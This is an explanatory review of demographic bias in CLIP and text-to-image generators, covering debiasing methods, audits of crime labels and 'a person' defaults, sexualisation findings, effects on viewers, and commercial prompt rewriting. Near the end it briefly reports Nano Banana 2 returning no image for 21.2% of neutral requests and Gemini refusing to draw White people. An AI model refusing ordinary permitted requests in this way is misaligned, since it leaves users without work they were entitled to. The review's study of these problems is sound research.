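In *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022) put two extra tokens in front of each query. A token is normally a word or part of a word, which the text encoder turns into a list of numbers. These two tokens don't stand for any word, and training adjusts their numbers directly while the rest of CLIP stays fixed.

The method trains the tokens against a small neural network called the adversary. For each face, the adversary receives only CLIP's scores for how well the picture matches ten texts, such as "a photo of a smart person" and "a photo of a criminal person", and predicts the person's gender. If CLIP tends to score men higher on "criminal", the adversary can use that difference. Training alternates every ten batches between improving the adversary's predictions and adjusting the tokens to make those predictions worse.

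Training against the adversary alone could produce tokens that make every picture match every text equally well, which would make CLIP useless. Berg and colleagues prevent this by also training the tokens to match ordinary photographs with their captions. With the adversary alone, the gender imbalance in search results fell by 69%, but CLIP's success at finding the photograph for a caption fell by 25%. With both kinds of training, the imbalance fell by 52% and search success rose by 3%. That rise overstates the improvement, because the extra training used photographs from the same collection as the test.

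### SANER

*SANER* (Hirota, Chen and colleagues, 2024), short for "societal attribute neutralizer", places a small network after CLIP's text encoder. Given an ordinary caption such as "A woman is eating salad", a program writes a neutral version ("A person is eating salad") and a version for each gender. The network learns to add a correction to the neutral version's embedding that reduces the standard deviation of its similarities with the gendered versions. For example, similarities of 0.90 with the male version and 0.86 with the female version have a standard deviation of 0.02, which would fall to zero if both were 0.88.

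The training also penalises any change to the embedding of the original caption, so a text containing "woman" should keep its meaning. Hirota and colleagues checked this by putting corrected text encoders into Stable Diffusion and requesting pictures of women and men in various occupations. All the pictures showed the requested gender with SANER, compared with 58% of those requested as female and 79% of those requested as male with projection.

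Hirota and colleagues measured skew in search results with MaxSkew@1000, which differs from the skew measure in tests of insulting labels. To calculate it, they divided the most over-represented group's share of the first 1,000 results by an even share, then took the natural logarithm. In searches for occupations, SANER reduced MaxSkew@1000 from 0.337 to 0.145, which means that the dominant gender's share fell from about 70% to 58%. Prompt Array reduced that share to 67%, and projection raised it to 73%. Accuracy on ImageNet was 65.4% for the original model, 65.2% with SANER and 64.1% with Prompt Array.

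The methods also differ in what a user needs to apply them:

| Method | Labels needed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bias Prompts | None, only prompts naming the groups | CLIP's text embeddings |
| Prompt Array | The group of each person in the training photographs | The inside of the text encoder, to train the tokens |
| SANER | None for people, only captioned images and lists of group words | CLIP's text and image embeddings |

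Al Sahili and colleagues tested only Bias Prompts on CLIP, saying that the other two methods need access that OpenAI doesn't give. This is mistaken, because OpenAI has released the model itself. Berg and colleagues developed their method on it, as did Hirota and colleagues.

### The side-by-side test

These are the results for crime labels on FairFace, before and after correction. The OpenCLIP models are those trained on 400 million pairs.

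| Model | Correction | Gender skew | Race skew | Faces given a crime label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller | Bias Prompts | 1.19 → 0.11 | 1.81 → 2.95 | 8% → 28% |
| CLIP, larger | Bias Prompts | 0.23 → 1.09 | 5.28 → 0.98 | 13% → 30% |
| OpenCLIP, smaller | Bias Prompts | 0.45 → 0.47 | 1.64 → 1.75 | 6% → 14% |
| OpenCLIP, smaller | Prompt Array | 0.45 → 0.71 | 1.64 → 1.51 | 6% → 6% |
| OpenCLIP, smaller | SANER | 0.45 → 0.21 | 1.64 → 1.49 | 6% → 10% |
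| OpenCLIP, larger | Bias Prompts | 2.18 → 0.12 | 2.76 → 4.31 | 3% → 9% |
| OpenCLIP, larger | Prompt Array | 2.18 → 2.23 | 2.76 → 2.14 | 3% → 3% |
| OpenCLIP, larger | SANER | 2.18 → 2.84 | 2.76 → 1.85 | 3% → 4% |

Bias Prompts nearly eliminated gender skew in the smaller CLIP model, but more than three times as many faces received a crime label. In the larger model, it had roughly the same effect on race skew, but gender skew rose almost fivefold and crime labels more than doubled. Al Sahili and colleagues tested Bias Prompts on six models with two sets of photographs, and crime labels became more common in all 12 comparisons. With Prompt Array, the share of faces given a crime label never changed by more than about two percentage points. SANER raised that share by up to four points on FairFace but hardly changed or slightly lowered it on PATA.

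Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that these corrections reduce harm without eliminating it, but in their own results, crime labels became much more common with Bias Prompts. They suggest that the methods behave differently across models because each model arranges its embeddings differently, and that corrections can overshoot in larger models. They advise developers to check the harm rate as well as the skew, but they don't explain the increase in crime labels.

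The list of labels may be part of the reason. An appendix lists 14 captions that name a race and a gender, such as "a photo of a white man", alongside the crime and animal captions. Al Sahili and colleagues applied the projection to every caption. This would have removed most of the meaning of the 14 harmless captions, but less of the meaning of "a photo of a thief", which names no group. The projection also removes whatever the columns of A have in common, which may include the idea of a person. CLIP would then have had few harmless labels that fitted a face, much as OpenAI's original list had none that fitted a child. Neither SANER nor Prompt Array caused a comparable rise. SANER largely preserves captions that name a group, and Prompt Array's tokens went in front of the crime captions, not the harmless ones.

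This explanation is untested and doesn't cover all the results. Al Sahili and colleagues also had the models choose between adjectives such as "powerful" and "powerless", where no label named a group. In the smaller CLIP model, Bias Prompts raised the share of faces given a negative adjective from 15% to 63%. SANER and Prompt Array caused similar jumps in some OpenCLIP models. These figures are less reliable than those for crime because the table repeats several values across different models, which suggests copying errors.

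The OpenCLIP results for Bias Prompts may be unreliable for another reason. Al Sahili and colleagues say they used the projection matrix that Chuang and colleagues released, and they describe the method as tuned on CLIP. If they applied a matrix computed from CLIP to OpenCLIP, it would have removed more or less arbitrary directions, because the two models don't share an embedding space. This problem doesn't affect the CLIP results.

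### Narrower gaps and more insults

Assuming men and women each make up half of the FairFace portraits, the smaller CLIP model originally gave a crime label to about 5% of one gender and 11% of the other. After Bias Prompts was applied, those shares rose to about 27% and 30%. The skew almost vanished, but both genders fared much worse. Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for making people more equal by making the better-off worse off, without helping anyone.

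There is still a case for judging a correction by the gap between groups. An insult that falls mainly on one group can reinforce a belief that its members are inferior, which is much of what makes it a representational harm. If a system calls people in every group criminals at the same rate, nobody learns from its labels to suspect a particular group, and users may notice sooner that the labels are worthless. A low overall rate can also hide the fact that a small group gets most of the insults.

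The case for measuring how evenly results are divided among groups is strongest for searches. A search for "a photo of a criminal" that shows 1,000 faces will still show 1,000 after any correction, and only the mix of people can change. The main bias tests in all three methods' original papers use searches or generated images, where the total is roughly fixed, so it makes sense that their developers chose this measure.

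In labelling, the number of insults isn't fixed, and the gap alone can rank corrections the wrong way round. Berg and colleagues repeated OpenAI's test on a medium-sized CLIP model, before and after adding tokens that they had trained to hide gender. These are the shares of faces that received a crime label:

| Faces | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White | 26.9% | 14.9% |
| Middle Eastern | 8.8% | 4.5% |
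| Latino | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Black | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Indian | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Southeast Asian | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| East Asian | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Every group received fewer crime labels, and the average share across the seven groups halved. Yet the race skew, calculated with Al Sahili and colleagues' formula, rose from about 10 to 18. Much of the increase came from Indian faces, whose share fell to 0.1%, or one or two photographs. Animal labels became slightly more common for some groups but stayed below 1%. Someone who looked only at skew would reject this correction and accept the one that gave more than a quarter of people a crime label.

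Developers of a product that labels people should therefore, at a minimum, look at each group's own rate as well as the gap, and ask whether anyone is better off. By that standard, Bias Prompts made the smaller CLIP model worse at labelling, at least by gender. Its effect on race in the larger model is harder to judge, because Al Sahili and colleagues don't report the share for each race. Some races may have received fewer crime labels, but the overall share rose from 13% to 30%, so any drop for them came with a much larger rise for others.

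### Corrections from 2025 and 2026

Bias Prompts also has a drawback when a user applies it to every search, including searches unrelated to people. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the gender correction in Bias Prompts lowered ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 65.1%. The correction also raised the dominant gender's share of search results from about 56% to 60% on UTKFace, but lowered it on FairFace.

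Their own method, RG-TTA, decides separately for each query whether to apply a correction. It finds the picture that best fits the query, then compares that picture's similarity to the query with its average similarity to a set of texts that name groups. If the first similarity exceeds the second by less than 0.02, RG-TTA treats the result as dependent on who is in the picture. It then adjusts the text encoder in up to ten small steps, rewarding results from under-represented groups, and resets the encoder before the next query.

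The dominant gender's share of the results fell from about 81% to 53% on FACET and from 56% to 53% on UTKFace. ImageNet accuracy rose from 68.3% to 70.4%. When Han and colleagues applied the correction to every query instead, accuracy dropped to 54.0%.

However, most of the gain in accuracy comes from the larger CLIP model that RG-TTA uses to score how well pictures fit a query, not from the correction. With a scoring model the same size as the corrected one, accuracy rose only to 68.7%, while the gender results stayed the same. RG-TTA hardly changed the age imbalance on FACET, and it is slow. A query took 4.5 milliseconds without RG-TTA, 111 when RG-TTA checked the query and applied no correction, and 467 when it corrected the results. Han and colleagues tested the decision about whether to correct mainly by checking that it separated searches on datasets of people from searches on ImageNet's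 objects, which is easier than sorting the mixed queries of real users.

Other recent methods look for group information inside the embedding instead of describing it in a prompt. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) criticises an earlier method that replaced the individual numbers in an embedding that were most closely linked to a group, and instead projects out a set of directions learned from data. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a network that breaks each embedding into many simpler features, then removes those linked to gender. Combined with a prompt-based correction, this brought the gender balance of search results 1.8 times closer to even than the best earlier method, by the paper's measure. One variant fully preserved accuracy at recognising hair colour. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) also edits features that researchers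 can inspect, and reduces search skew about as much as earlier methods.

Bias Prompts, Prompt Array and SANER correct text and don't change CLIP's image encoder, so they may leave much of the problem uncorrected. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) reports that in one test, correcting only the image encoder closed CLIP's gender gap completely and worked about as well as correcting the whole model. In PaliGemma 2, a model that answers in text, correcting the text side was enough to bring the gap close to zero.

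The trade-off between gender and race in Al Sahili and colleagues' results may also have a geometric cause. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) studied pictures of cars with two misleading clues, the background and a nearby object. The directions for these clues overlapped in CLIP's embedding space, with a cosine similarity of 0.58. Removing one direction left part of the other behind, and the classifier then relied on what remained. If the directions for gender and race overlap similarly, correcting one bias could make the other worse.

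A simple classifier using uncorrected CLIP embeddings was right 38.7% of the time on pictures where both clues pointed to the wrong answer. With PRISM, a 2025 correction that uses a language model to choose which clues to remove, accuracy fell to 3.2%. It rose only to 17.7% when PRISM was given the exact clues to remove. Mertia and colleagues' own method, which needs no description of the clues, reached 81.2%. It finds pictures of different classes that CLIP places unusually close together, which nearly always share a misleading clue, and learns to move them apart. That result is only for cars, though, and the method needs a correct class label for every training picture. Such labels are easy to provide for types of car, but no photograph of a face can justify a label such as "criminal".

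## Image generators asked for "a person"

CLIP can label a White person without mentioning race, but an image generator asked for "a person" has to draw someone with a particular appearance. The same prompt produces a different face each time, so researchers study a generator's default by running the prompt many times and examining who appears.

### Stable Diffusion in 2023

In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1, then the newest open version, for images of people. Their basic prompt was "a front-facing photo of a person". Another 135 prompts named a gender (man, woman or person of nonbinary gender), one of six continents, one of 27 countries, or a gender together with a place. They generated 50 images from each prompt, 6,800 in all.

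The researchers measured how closely the images for "a person" resembled those for the other prompts, without labeling anyone's race or gender. For each comparison, they calculated the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of every possible pair of images, one from each prompt, then averaged the 2,500 results.

| "A person" compared with | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| A man | 0.64 |
| A woman | 0.59 |
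| A person of nonbinary gender | 0.41 |
| A person from Europe | 0.71 |
| A person from North America | 0.68 |
| A person from Oceania | 0.64 |
| A person from Latin America | 0.49 |
| A person from Asia | 0.43 |
| A person from Africa | 0.41 |

Among countries, the images for the United States (0.77) and the United Kingdom (0.76) were most similar to those for "a person", and the images for Papua New Guinea (0.31) were least similar. The images for "a person from Oceania" looked much more like those for Australia (0.77) than those for Papua New Guinea (0.31). Ghosh and Caliskan regard this as erasing the region's Indigenous peoples.

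The researchers also compared pairs of images by eye, sorting them into five categories from very similar to very dissimilar. Their judgements agreed well with the scores (kappa = 0.84). Scores above 0.63 mostly went with "very similar" and scores from 0.51 to 0.63 with "somewhat similar", so the scores for men and women fall just on either side of 0.63. The preference for men is based on that small difference. The preference for Western countries is much larger and is visible in the images. The faces for "a person", Europe and the United States are light-skinned, while those for Africa and Papua New Guinea are dark-skinned.

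The regional result also survives a quirk of the method. If all the embeddings have length one, the average over every pair of images equals the dot product of the two sets' average embeddings:

(1/2500) Σ_i Σ_j u_i · w_j = ū · w̄

The more the images in a set differ from one another, the shorter their average embedding is, which tends to lower the set's score against any other set. The images of Americans, Britons and Australians varied far more than those of Ethiopians and Papua New Guineans. This should have lowered their scores against "a person", yet those scores were still the highest.

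Some individual figures are harder to believe. "A person from Papua New Guinea" has a similarity of only 0.31 with "a man from Papua New Guinea", no higher than with "a person" with no country stated. CLIP is also a questionable measure, since it has a White default too. Ghosh and Caliskan defend this choice by noting that Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's embeddings, but that makes it harder to separate the generator's bias from the measure's. Their comparison of the images by eye is stronger evidence than the CLIP scores.

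In a University of Washington news article, Ghosh doubted that better training data alone would solve the problem, because people have used "person" and "man" interchangeably for generations.

### Sexualised images of women

Ghosh and Caliskan noticed the sexual content by accident, when Stable Diffusion's safety filter replaced some of the images of women with black squares, including 17 of the 150 for Colombia, Venezuela and Peru. They then ran the images through a detector that gives each one a probability for each of five categories. "Sexy" covers images that are sexually explicit but not pornographic, and "neutral" covers ordinary ones.

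| Country in the prompt for a woman | Average "sexy" score | Average "neutral" score |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Colombia | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Peru | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Mexico | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| India | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| United States | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Egypt | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| United Kingdom | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Ethiopia | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Japan | 0.13 | 0.90 |

The score for "man" was 0.04. The images of American and European women were mostly headshots, while those of Latin American, Mexican, Indian and Egyptian women emphasised the breasts and hips.

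The paper's title attributes the pattern to women of colour in general, but the scores support this mainly for Latin American and Mexican women. Egyptian women scored lower than American women, and Ethiopian and Japanese women scored lower than British women. The exact numbers are also doubtful, because the two columns for Colombia add up to 1.24, and the probabilities of all five categories can't total more than one if the categories are mutually exclusive.

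Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022) had earlier found related problems in CLIP itself. In *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, they tested eight versions of CLIP and one of OpenCLIP. Sexual objectification means treating a person as a body or a collection of body parts. Psychologists have found that people attribute fewer emotions and thoughts to someone they see this way.

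The researchers used standardised photographs of ten White women, who showed the same emotions once in a black shirt and once in a black bra. They tested whether models matched texts naming the emotion, such as "angry woman", more closely with the clothed photographs, and texts without it, such as "woman", more closely with the partly clothed ones. Seven of the nine models did this for anger, usually with a large effect. The pattern was also common for sadness, but happiness showed no consistent effect, and one model showed a strong effect in the opposite direction. A captioning program built on CLIP used emotion words less than half as often for the partly clothed women as for the clothed ones.

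Wolfe and colleagues also compared ordinary photographs of professional women and men, 20 of each per field. Relative to words for the profession, phrases about sex were closer to the photographs of women than to those of men in eight models for business, seven for medicine and three for science.

The researchers prompted image generators with only an age from 12 to 18 and the word "girl" or "boy". The detector flagged up to 73% of VQGAN-CLIP's images of girls as sexualised, and up to 42% of Stable Diffusion's. For boys, the figure never exceeded 9%. To check the detector, two researchers labelled 200 of the VQGAN-CLIP images for age 18, and both labelled more of them as sexualised than the detector had flagged. The detector is therefore unlikely to have inflated the overall rate.

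### Two commercial generators in January 2026

Roberto Balestri's *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* audited two newer commercial systems, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (also called Nano Banana) and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. He used the versions available on 28 January 2026 through the companies' APIs, with default settings. The four prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". He ran each prompt 400 times on each model, for 3,200 images in total.

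DeepFace, an open program for analysing faces, then estimated each person's race, gender and age.

| Perceived race | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1,535 (95.9%) | 1,550 (96.9%) |
| Latino | 42 (2.6%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Middle Eastern | 23 (1.4%) | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 38 (2.4%) |
| Asian | 0 | 6 (0.4%) |

The zeros are unlikely to be due to chance. If even 0.2% of Gemini's images showed someone DeepFace would label Black, the probability of finding at least one in 1,600 images would be about 96%.

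The two models had opposite gender defaults. Gemini produced 93.7% women and GPT Image 1.5 produced 70.6% men, but the second figure depends heavily on the wording:

| Prompt | Women, Gemini | Women, GPT | Average age, Gemini | Average age, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% | 24.1 | 33.7 |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% | 28.1 | 31.2 |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% | 25.3 | 32.9 |
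| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% | 28.5 | 29.0 |

Without "someone", GPT Image 1.5's share of men would have been 85% instead of 70.6%. The four expressions mean nearly the same thing, but a study that used only one of them could have reported either that the model draws almost no women or that it draws mostly women. The racial default hardly depended on the wording.

Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for a male bias in its training data, while OpenAI's model stayed closer to the web. He could not test this from outside the companies.

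Both models drew mainly young adults, with an average estimated age of 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT. Children and old people were rare. In GPT's images, the average age fell as the share of women rose, possibly because GPT may tend to draw women younger than men. In Gemini's images, the prompts that produced the most women had the highest average age, so any such tendency isn't common to both models.

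The prompts were all in English. Anyone repeating the audit in other languages could borrow from *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, which searched Google Images for "person" in 37 countries, using each country's main language. The word for "person" has the same form for men and women even in Spanish, where a doctor has to be *el doctor* or *la doctora*.

### Measuring skin tone

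Balestri also measured skin tone, because people with the same racial label can have very different skin. This is difficult because generators often add warm or dramatic lighting, which changes the colour of the pixels without changing the person depicted.

His program first corrected the colours. It evened out the contrast in lightness across small areas, then blended the result half and half with the original to avoid exaggerating the skin's texture. Next, it treated the brightest background pixels as white and shifted all the colours in the image to match. It left the face out of this calculation because a correction based on the whole picture would remove the warm tones of skin as if they were a colour cast.

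The program then located 468 points on the face and used them to draw a mask over the skin. It left out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth, and extended the mask upwards to cover the forehead.

To get one colour from the thousands of pixels in the mask, it sorted them into four clusters of similar colours. Starting with the largest, it added clusters until they held at least 36% of the pixels, then averaged their central colours, weighted by size. This leaves out small patches of glare or deep shadow. Suppose the two largest clusters hold 34% and 30% of the pixels and have a lightness of 70 and 62. The first is too small by itself, so the program uses both:

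(34 × 70 + 30 × 62) / 64 = 66.25

If the first cluster had held 37% of the pixels, the program would have used it alone and recorded a lightness of 70.

Finally, the program matched this colour to the nearest shade on the Monk scale, which has ten shades from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). It measured distance in CIELAB, a colour system with one number for lightness (L), one for green to red (a) and one for blue to yellow (b), designed so that equal distances look about equally different to people. The simplest distance is

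distance = √( (L₁ − L₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)² )

The paper names this formula in one place and the more elaborate CIEDE2000 in another, so it is unclear which produced the results. Balestri also matched each colour to two other scales, including the six-type Fitzpatrick scale.

| Prompt | Monk average, Gemini | Monk average, GPT | Types I–II, Gemini | Types I–II, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 4.16 | 3.50 | 69% | 89% |
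| "a person" | 5.14 | 3.52 | 28% | 94% |
| "an individual" | 4.46 | 3.85 | 51% | 90% |
| "someone" | 4.49 | 3.42 | 69% | 93% |

The two models' faces thus had almost the same racial mix but differed in skin tone. About nine in ten of GPT's faces had one of the two lightest Fitzpatrick skin types, and none had either of the two darkest. Gemini drew more medium tones, but the two darkest types made up at most about 6% of its faces for any prompt.

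Lighting could account for part of the difference between the models. In earlier experiments that Balestri cites, lighting, cameras and backgrounds could shift apparent skin tone by more than one Monk shade, and for two of the four prompts the models differ by less than that. His correction also assumes that the brightest part of the background is white, an assumption that fails if the person stands in front of a yellow wall.

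Make-up may also have affected the skin tone measurements. Balestri reports that the women had darker measured skin than the men, and he noticed that the generators often gave women blush and warm-toned make-up, which the mask doesn't exclude. However, the averages for GPT's prompts don't follow this pattern. "Someone", the only prompt that produced mostly women, had the lightest average skin, and "an individual", with 92% men, had the darkest.

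A more serious problem is that the race and skin-tone results conflict. DeepFace labelled 38 of GPT's 1,600 faces Black, but only about four of the 1,600 had a Fitzpatrick type of IV or darker, so at least 34 of the faces labelled Black measured as type III or lighter. In Gemini's images, about 245 faces had type IV or darker, but DeepFace labelled only 65 as anything other than White, so it labelled as White at least 180 people with medium or dark measured skin. Race and skin tone aren't the same thing, and some White people have tanned skin, but mismatches this large suggest that DeepFace, the skin measurement or both made many mistakes.

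Human raters could have resolved this, but the audit relied on automatic labels. Its main finding would hold even with fairly large labeling errors. Even if every Gemini face with type IV or darker belonged to someone who wasn't White, most of the remaining 85% would still be labeled White. The exact figure of 96% is less reliable, especially for Gemini.

### Audits from autumn 2026

Later audits covered newer generators but mostly used more specific prompts than "a person", so they test the default less directly.

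The closest study is *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026), which tested fast, cheap versions of three generators: Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell. The prompts asked for "a person" with one of 50 occupations, 50 places of origin in the United States or 50 surnames, and each model generated 100 images per prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the race of each face. The researchers then compared the results with US census data, which they treat as a reference point and not as the correct answer.

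Imagen over-represented White people more than the other two models did, and the people it drew had lighter, more uniform skin tones. Mucher and colleagues chose many of the surnames and places because one racial group is especially common among them, so the prompts contained cues about race. Over-representing White people despite those cues is stronger evidence of a default than doing so for "a person". Stable Diffusion diverged most from the census overall but had the widest range of skin tones, so a generator can draw varied people and still misrepresent local populations.

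*Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) found that the people depicted differ greatly depending on whether the prompt asks for one person or several. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4 usually depicted teams with a mix of skin tones, and GPT Image 2 showed no significant preference for men in groups. Imagen 4 still favoured men in groups, but much less than in pictures of one person. An audit that uses only portraits would therefore miss some of the diversity these models produce, though that diversity doesn't help a user who needs a picture of one engineer.

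*IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) tested 1,831 neutral prompts on four generators, including GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. Another AI model, Qwen3-VL, rated how stereotyped each image was from 0 to 5. All four averaged between 3.2 and 3.5. GPT Image 2 scored highest, even though it followed its prompts most accurately. Nano Banana 2 scored lowest, but it returned no image for 21.2% of requests, mostly those about race, religion and professions, and its score might have been different if it had produced those images.

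Generators also make some groups look more attractive than others. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) audited 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026. Its main prompts specified a person's group, sex and occupation but not their looks. In every generator, White faces scored higher on average than Black or Nigerian faces on two automatic measures of attractiveness.

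These measures were trained on human ratings, so they could have learned the raters' prejudices. One was trained only on Asian and White faces, rated by people in China. Alvero and colleagues therefore scored photographs of real people as well. The gap between White and Black faces was 0.23 and 0.38 standard deviations in the photographs, but 0.61 and 0.74 in the generated images. A measure that always added the same amount to White faces' scores would give equal gaps in both, so the generators appear to widen the difference. The comparison can't rule out that the measures raise a White face's score more for the same improvement, such as smoother skin.

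These audits show that newer generators still have stereotyped defaults, and Imagen's lean towards White faces resembles Balestri's result. The audits don't establish whether GPT Image 2 or Nano Banana 2 would still draw a White person about 96% of the time when asked for "a person".

### Whether skewed images change what viewers believe

In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) provide some of the best evidence that skewed images affect the people who see them, though their images came from Google, not a generator. They first collected the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and had people label the gender of the faces. On a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), the 685 occupations they could match to official US statistics averaged 0.15 in the images and 0.08 in the workforce, or about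 57.5% and 54% men.

They then ran an experiment with a nationally representative US sample, and 423 people completed it. Each participant in two of the groups looked up 22 occupations. One group searched Google Images and uploaded a picture of each, and the other searched Google News and uploaded a written description. A control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants rated which gender they most associated with an occupation, on the same scale from −1 to 1.

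The image group's associations were on average 0.06 stronger than those of the other two groups, while the text and control groups hardly differed. The gap was much larger for some occupations, such as "model", which the text group gave an average of −0.32 and the image group −0.62. Part of the reason is that a picture of a person usually shows a gender, while a text can leave it out. But when both showed a gender, the picture still had the stronger effect.

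Participants gave these ratings immediately after choosing a picture, so some may have been describing the picture instead of a changed belief. Guilbeault and colleagues also gave them an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair men with science and women with the liberal arts. The image group showed more bias than the control group immediately afterwards and three days later, which suggests a lasting effect. However, the difference between the image and text groups wasn't statistically significant, and psychologists dispute how reliable the test is.

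Experiments with AI systems suggest the same. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) compared people who saw faces from Stable Diffusion XL with people who saw a more inclusive set. It describes four experiments, one on race, one on gender and two on images of Middle Eastern men and women, and reports that AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes.

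*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that Stable Diffusion's images can bias people's social judgements, and examines the underlying process in a simpler task. People estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right, alongside a program that overstated it by about 25 points. Their own estimates rose by about 2 points, even though they gave each one before seeing the program's answer. The bias kept growing in a follow-up with longer exposure. Participants thought that an accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had influenced them equally. If the same is true of pictures, viewers' own reports would understate a generator's influence on them.

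Alvero and colleagues tested whether seeing AI-generated faces changes how people judge real job candidates. They had 570 US adults rate applicants for a customer service job. Some participants saw eight applicants with AI-generated faces, while others saw eight with ordinary or retouched photographs. Everyone also rated the same twelve real candidates, who were mixed in with the other applicants. Participants who saw the AI faces would have invited 72.5% of the real candidates to an interview, compared with 77.4% for those who saw ordinary photographs. They also rated the real candidates as slightly less trustworthy and less suitable for the job. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

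The researchers had chosen the AI faces for their looks. Their attractiveness averaged 5.75 out of 7, compared with 2.99 for the real faces they replaced, and the two sets were not matched by race. The drop in interviews may therefore be smaller with a generator's ordinary output. The experiment also didn't test whether seeing a run of White faces changes how people judge candidates of other races.

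## Prompt rewriting in commercial image generators

In many commercial image generators, a language model first rewrites the user's prompt into a longer, more detailed one, and the image model works from the new version. Researchers call this step prompt revision. It can determine who appears in the picture, and OpenAI has used it to counter the demographic defaults of its image models. Unlike a correction to CLIP's embeddings, the revision is written in plain language, so anyone who sees the rewritten prompt can read what the software added.

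Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, collected thousands of these rewrites. When they asked OpenAI's DALL-E 3 for "a family", the language model described five people at a picnic: an East Asian mother, a White father, a Black teenage girl, a South Asian boy and a Middle Eastern toddler. When they asked Google's Imagen 4 for "a couple", the rewrite described a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset, with details of their hair and clothes but not their race. The first rewrite replaces the image model's racial default with a deliberate mix. The second leaves race unspecified, so the image model's default still applies, but it rules out a same-sex couple, which the user's prompt allowed.

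Companies rewrite prompts partly to get better pictures, since most users type only a few words. In an example from Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, a user asks for a raccoon in formal clothes, and the rewriter adds a bow tie, a crisp white shirt and a swirling background. Rewriting also helps enforce company rules. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT removes the names of public figures, describes branded objects in generic terms and gives people specific attributes.

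### OpenAI's changes to DALL-E

Some of the bias that OpenAI set out to correct came from its own safety measures. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that filtering the training data created or amplified demographic biases, and gives the prompt "a ceo" as an example. According to the DALL-E 3 system card, part of the reason is that women appeared in a disproportionate share of the sexual images that the filters caught, so stricter filters made the model less likely to draw women. OpenAI loosened its broadest filters for DALL-E 3 and relied more on narrow ones.

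In 2022, OpenAI announced a correction applied outside the image model in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. When a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter", the system applied a technique intended to make the images reflect the diversity of the world's population. OpenAI didn't explain in the announcement how the technique worked, but reported that users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique applied.

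The twelvefold increase is hard to interpret without the underlying percentages. At most about 8% of users could have said the images looked diverse before the change, since no more than 100% could say so after it. The increase could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. Looking diverse is also a much easier standard to meet than matching the world's population.

When OpenAI released DALL-E 3 in October 2023, it was open about rewriting users' prompts. GPT-4, the language model then behind ChatGPT, turned vague requests into detailed prompts. In an early trial with more than 100,000 requests, OpenAI found that the people in the images were mostly White, young and female. It then tuned ChatGPT's instructions so the rewrites would describe more varied people.

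OpenAI scored several versions of its prompt-rewriting system on how well they changed the prompts, though the scores are meaningful only relative to each other. The tuned instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and adding a second language model to rewrite the prompt again raised it to 77.1. OpenAI launched with the instructions alone, citing speed, performance and user experience, so the first public version had only about a fifth of the improvement achieved in testing.

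The system card also reports that some early rewrites mistakenly added people to scenes that had none, or gave human characteristics to things that weren't human. Describing one person could also change how another looked. In a prompt about a woman playing the violin beside a guitarist, calling the guitarist Asian made the violinist look Asian too, but calling him African didn't change her race in the same way. To produce a varied group, a rewriter may therefore have to describe every member.

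OpenAI's stated aim had also changed. In 2022 it wanted to reflect the world's population, but in 2023 it conceded that its choices might not match the make-up of "every, or even any" culture or region. The later statement more accurately describes an image of a picnic with five racial groups in one family, but it gives outsiders no target against which to check the results.

### Google's suspension of images of people

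Google added image generation to its Gemini app in early February 2024, using the Imagen 2 model. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and complaining that Gemini refused to draw White people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). Google paused all images of people and published an explanation the next day, Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports.

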